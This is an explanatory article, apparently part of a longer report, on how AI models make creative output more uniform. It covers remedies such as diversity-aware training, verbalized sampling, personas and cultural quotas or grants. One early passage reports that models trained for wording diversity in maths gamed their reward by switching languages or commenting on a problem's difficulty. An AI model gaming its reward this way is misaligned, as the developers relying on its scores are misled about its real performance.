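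Any loss of quality from DARLING was small. On one set of hard requests, the smaller model won 31.1 per cent of comparisons after DARLING and 33.9 per cent after quality-only training, a gap within the margin of error. Measuring diversity by wording instead of meaning worked worse. In maths, models trained that way learned to increase their reward by switching languages or remarking on how difficult the problem was.

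One of the team's examples shows another drawback. A user asked for one online shop that sells leather wallets, without an explanation. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but justified each choice at length.

Developers can also change which answers they use as examples. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of a batch. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept this training procedure but chose different pairs. They preferred the most unusual of the answers that scored close to the best, and rejected the most ordinary of those that scored close to the worst. The developer decides how close the scores must be, and allowing a wider gap risks lower quality.

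The team asked Llama 3.1 8B for random people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. The original model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. The new method produced up to 30 per cent more variety than the original model and up to 45.6 per cent more than standard preference tuning. Variety rose by 74.6 per cent in tests of creative writing, one of which asked only for five keywords that a story might use.

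A more direct fix is to find the examples that cause a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. A developer could remove or rewrite those stories, but the model might just develop another habit, since Fortier and colleagues found that a model tuned on hardly any metaphors still used the same comparison for most topics.

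### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Most people cannot retrain a model, but they can change their prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' bias towards typical text, proposed a technique called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10 per cent.

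A heavily tuned model tends to return the most probable reply to any request, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke. If the request is for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most probable reply is a plausible account of how jokes vary. The model can write this account in a single reply without picking at random, using what it learned in pretraining about how common each kind of joke is.

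Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models to name a US state. When asked directly, the models kept naming California and Texas. But the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave for the states, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts, and when they ruled out 42 it usually chose 37. A higher temperature could not have fixed this. For some requests, the model favoured its first option over its second so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

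GPT-4o was better at describing variation in public opinion than at producing it, though its descriptions were still some way off. Jang and colleagues tested it on 100 American survey questions. When the model played 100 different respondents for each question, about 46 per cent of its answers would have had to change to match the public's. When it estimated the split of opinion in one reply, the figure was 22 per cent.

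For creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from one model family, Tülu 3, through its stages of tuning. The untuned model scored 45.4. After preference tuning, the score was 10.8 with direct requests, less than a quarter of the original, and about 30 with verbalized sampling, or two-thirds.

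They also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Direct request | List of several | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for all the answers in one request gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model avoiding repetition within a reply, rather than from the probabilities.

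Quality fell somewhat when models had to write several answers at once, more in small models than in large ones. It also falls if the list gets too long. Having the model reason before answering avoided the loss in larger models. The variety can also be useful for training later models. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths problems and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on maths tests before this training, 30.6 per cent after training on problems from direct requests, and 36.1 per cent after training on problems from verbalized sampling.

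When a tool offers a list of options, the variety of the finished work depends on which ones people choose. Suppose a thousand people each receive the same five metaphors for time. If they choose at random, the effective number of metaphors they use is 5. If 80 per cent choose the metaphor of a river and the rest divide equally among the other four, it is 2.2. Each user has seen more variety than a direct request would have given them, but their collective work is much less varied than the list. A tool that picked one answer at random for each user would do more for collective diversity, although each user would see only one option.

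Another option is to switch between models. Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models by how many distinct, good answers they gave to the same requests, and no model was best on every request. Always using the best overall model achieved 23.8 per cent of the possible score. Choosing the best model for each request would have achieved 33.0 per cent, but a program trained to predict the best model achieved only 26.3 per cent.

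### Ten personas for the same story task

A writing tool can give different people different suggestions. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with plots GPT-4o wrote in the style of ten invented characters, 30 for each. Each character had its own background, interests and way of thinking. On a 100-point scale, average similarity was 91.0 among 30 plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt and 82.9 between plots by different characters.

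Wan and Kalman then had people write eight-sentence stories, with or without plots drawn at random from the 300. They analysed 97 stories. The table shows how much access to AI ideas changed a story's similarity to the others in its group:

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, one prompt for everyone | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Wan and Kalman, ten personas | −0.49 | −0.36 |

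The two decreases are too small to distinguish from no change, but the margin of error on the first is about 0.9 points either way, which rules out an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found. In another analysis, Wan and Kalman found that stories written with one idea were significantly more varied than unaided ones, but a more cautious version of the test did not confirm this.

The main weakness is that nobody in the new experiment received plots from a uniform prompt. The evidence that personas helped therefore comes from comparing two studies with different participants and models. Wan and Kalman also did not ask readers to rate the stories, so it is unknown whether writers kept the gains in novelty and enjoyment that made AI ideas attractive.

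Personas have their own drawbacks. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy, and the least distinctive was Elena, a North American entrepreneur. Dhingra reviews evidence that models tie marginalised groups to stereotyped roles, and a tool that creates variety by assigning personalities to regions could spread such stereotypes. A fixed set of personas also provides less variety as more people use it. Ten may be plenty for 97 writers, but a million writers would share the same ten.

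### Having ideas before seeing the model's

Li, Hu and colleagues found that stories kept more variety when people planned them. Dong and Yakura (2026) tested the same principle with short texts in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people, half of them native English speakers, to invent and explain metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a terrible film. Some worked alone, some received five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and the rest wrote their own metaphor and then received suggestions for the explanation only.

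The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the rest of its group's metaphors on the same topic, so lower figures mean more variety:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Non-native speakers' writing was more varied than native speakers' when they worked alone, and it stayed more varied when AI helped only with the explanation. When AI supplied the metaphors, the difference became too small to detect.

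The third group's metaphors unsurprisingly stayed varied, because they were made without AI. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, the work of both AI groups was more uniform than that of people working alone. The workflow kept the ideas varied but not the wording, and Burtch found the same split in computer programs.

Timing may matter less when people only brainstorm. In an experiment with 60 people, *Timing Matters* (2025) found that those who thought of ideas before using a model had less overlap with the model's ideas than those who used it from the start, but their own ideas were not significantly more diverse.

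Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could stand in for the writers. They gave three models a description of every participant, including age, education and first language, and asked them to do the same metaphor-writing task. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced about three-quarters as much variety as people working alone. Every simulated group was more uniform than every human group, including the people who had used AI's metaphors.

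Raising the temperature added variety, but only up to a limit still below the human range. Only GPT-4o mini at the maximum temperature went past that limit, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. People's metaphors were varied and made sense.

### Recommendations, quotas and grants

Platforms can test changes to recommendation settings with randomised trials, so the evidence for these changes is better than for most cultural policy. In the podcast trial, personal suggestions spread listening across more shows than a popularity list did, though each listener heard a narrower range. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, giving popular products less weight removed most of the extra concentration that recommendations caused. Platforms could also hide popularity counts. People who could not see these counts made more varied drawings in an experiment, but it did not involve a real platform.

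Governments mostly work through quotas and subsidies, which they can apply at different points:

- **What people hear.** France sets a minimum share of French-language songs on the radio.
- **What a catalogue contains.** The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires European works to make up at least 30 per cent of the catalogues of on-demand video services.
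- **What companies pay for.** A law that Australia passed in November 2025 requires large streaming services to spend a minimum share on new Australian programmes.

The Australian law acts on production and the French rule on consumption. A catalogue quota guarantees neither new production nor consumption, because a service can meet it by buying old films and viewers may ignore the additions.

All three rules are based on a work's origin or language, not on how different it is. Suppose a radio station divides its time equally among five foreign genres, and a new quota reserves 40 per cent of its time for local songs. The effective number of genres rises from 5 to only 5.1 if all the local songs belong to one new genre, but to 8.0 if they are spread equally over three new genres. A quota therefore needs a varied local scene to add much variety. It may help to pay for that scene but cannot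 create it by itself, and it doesn't stop local producers from all using the same model.

Grants support new work more directly. From 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week for three years, choosing them at random from eligible applicants. The random selection let researchers compare recipients with applicants who missed out, and they found that recipients spent more time on their art. In October 2025 the government announced that it would make the scheme permanent. The evaluation covered the artists' time, finances and wellbeing, so it does not show whether their work was more varied.

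Such support matters more if later models train on AI output, because in theoretical work on retraining, a steady supply of independent human work keeps models from collapsing. Falahati and colleagues showed that selection by people with different tastes can also help. A funding body could apply both ideas by giving several panels with different tastes their own budgets, instead of asking one panel to agree on a ranking, but this is an inference from theory.

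International bodies have so far done more to raise the issue than to test remedies. UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity supports states' right to protect and promote their own cultural expression. AI was one of the subjects at UNESCO's world conference on cultural policy in Barcelona in autumn 2025. Dong and Yakura suggest rules that organisations could adopt, such as reserving the first round of ideas for people, letting contributors work in their own languages and rewarding originality over speed. Their experiment tested parts of these proposals with individuals, but not in a company or school.

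### Who would pay for variety?

Variety is not always desirable. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The reply should offer a range of treatments but not a range of safe doses. Rewarding variety in every kind of answer would make some answers worse, so these methods need a way to identify which parts of a reply should vary.

Useful variety often benefits people other than those who pay for it. If a thousand small firms ask a model for a slogan and receive nearly the same one, each may be happy with its slogan until it sees the others. A developer that spent more on varied slogans would bear the whole cost, while the benefit would be spread over everyone who reads advertisements.

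Developers have one reason of their own to want variety. *PRISM* (2026) explains that when a model's repeated attempts at a problem are all variants of one solution, the model has little left to learn from and its improvement stalls. DARLING's results in maths suggest the same. But a company can encourage exploration during training and still release an assistant that gives everybody the same answer.

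Writers face a similar conflict, because the kind of AI help that raised their ratings most, on average, also made the collection of metaphors most uniform. Another 351 people rated Dong and Yakura's metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. When AI suggested metaphors, native speakers' work scored almost 5 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise, and both native and non-native speakers' work scored 3 to 4 points higher for aptness and explanation. When AI helped only with explanations, native speakers gained less in novelty, and non-native speakers had no clear gain in it.

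The one exception was non-native speakers who wrote their own metaphor and used AI in their first language, with a translation at the end. They got higher ratings than people without AI and also produced a more varied collection. Only about forty people chose to work that way, and they may have differed from the others to begin with. If a larger trial that assigned the language at random gave the same result, a writing tool could offer this option to increase variety without lowering its users' ratings.
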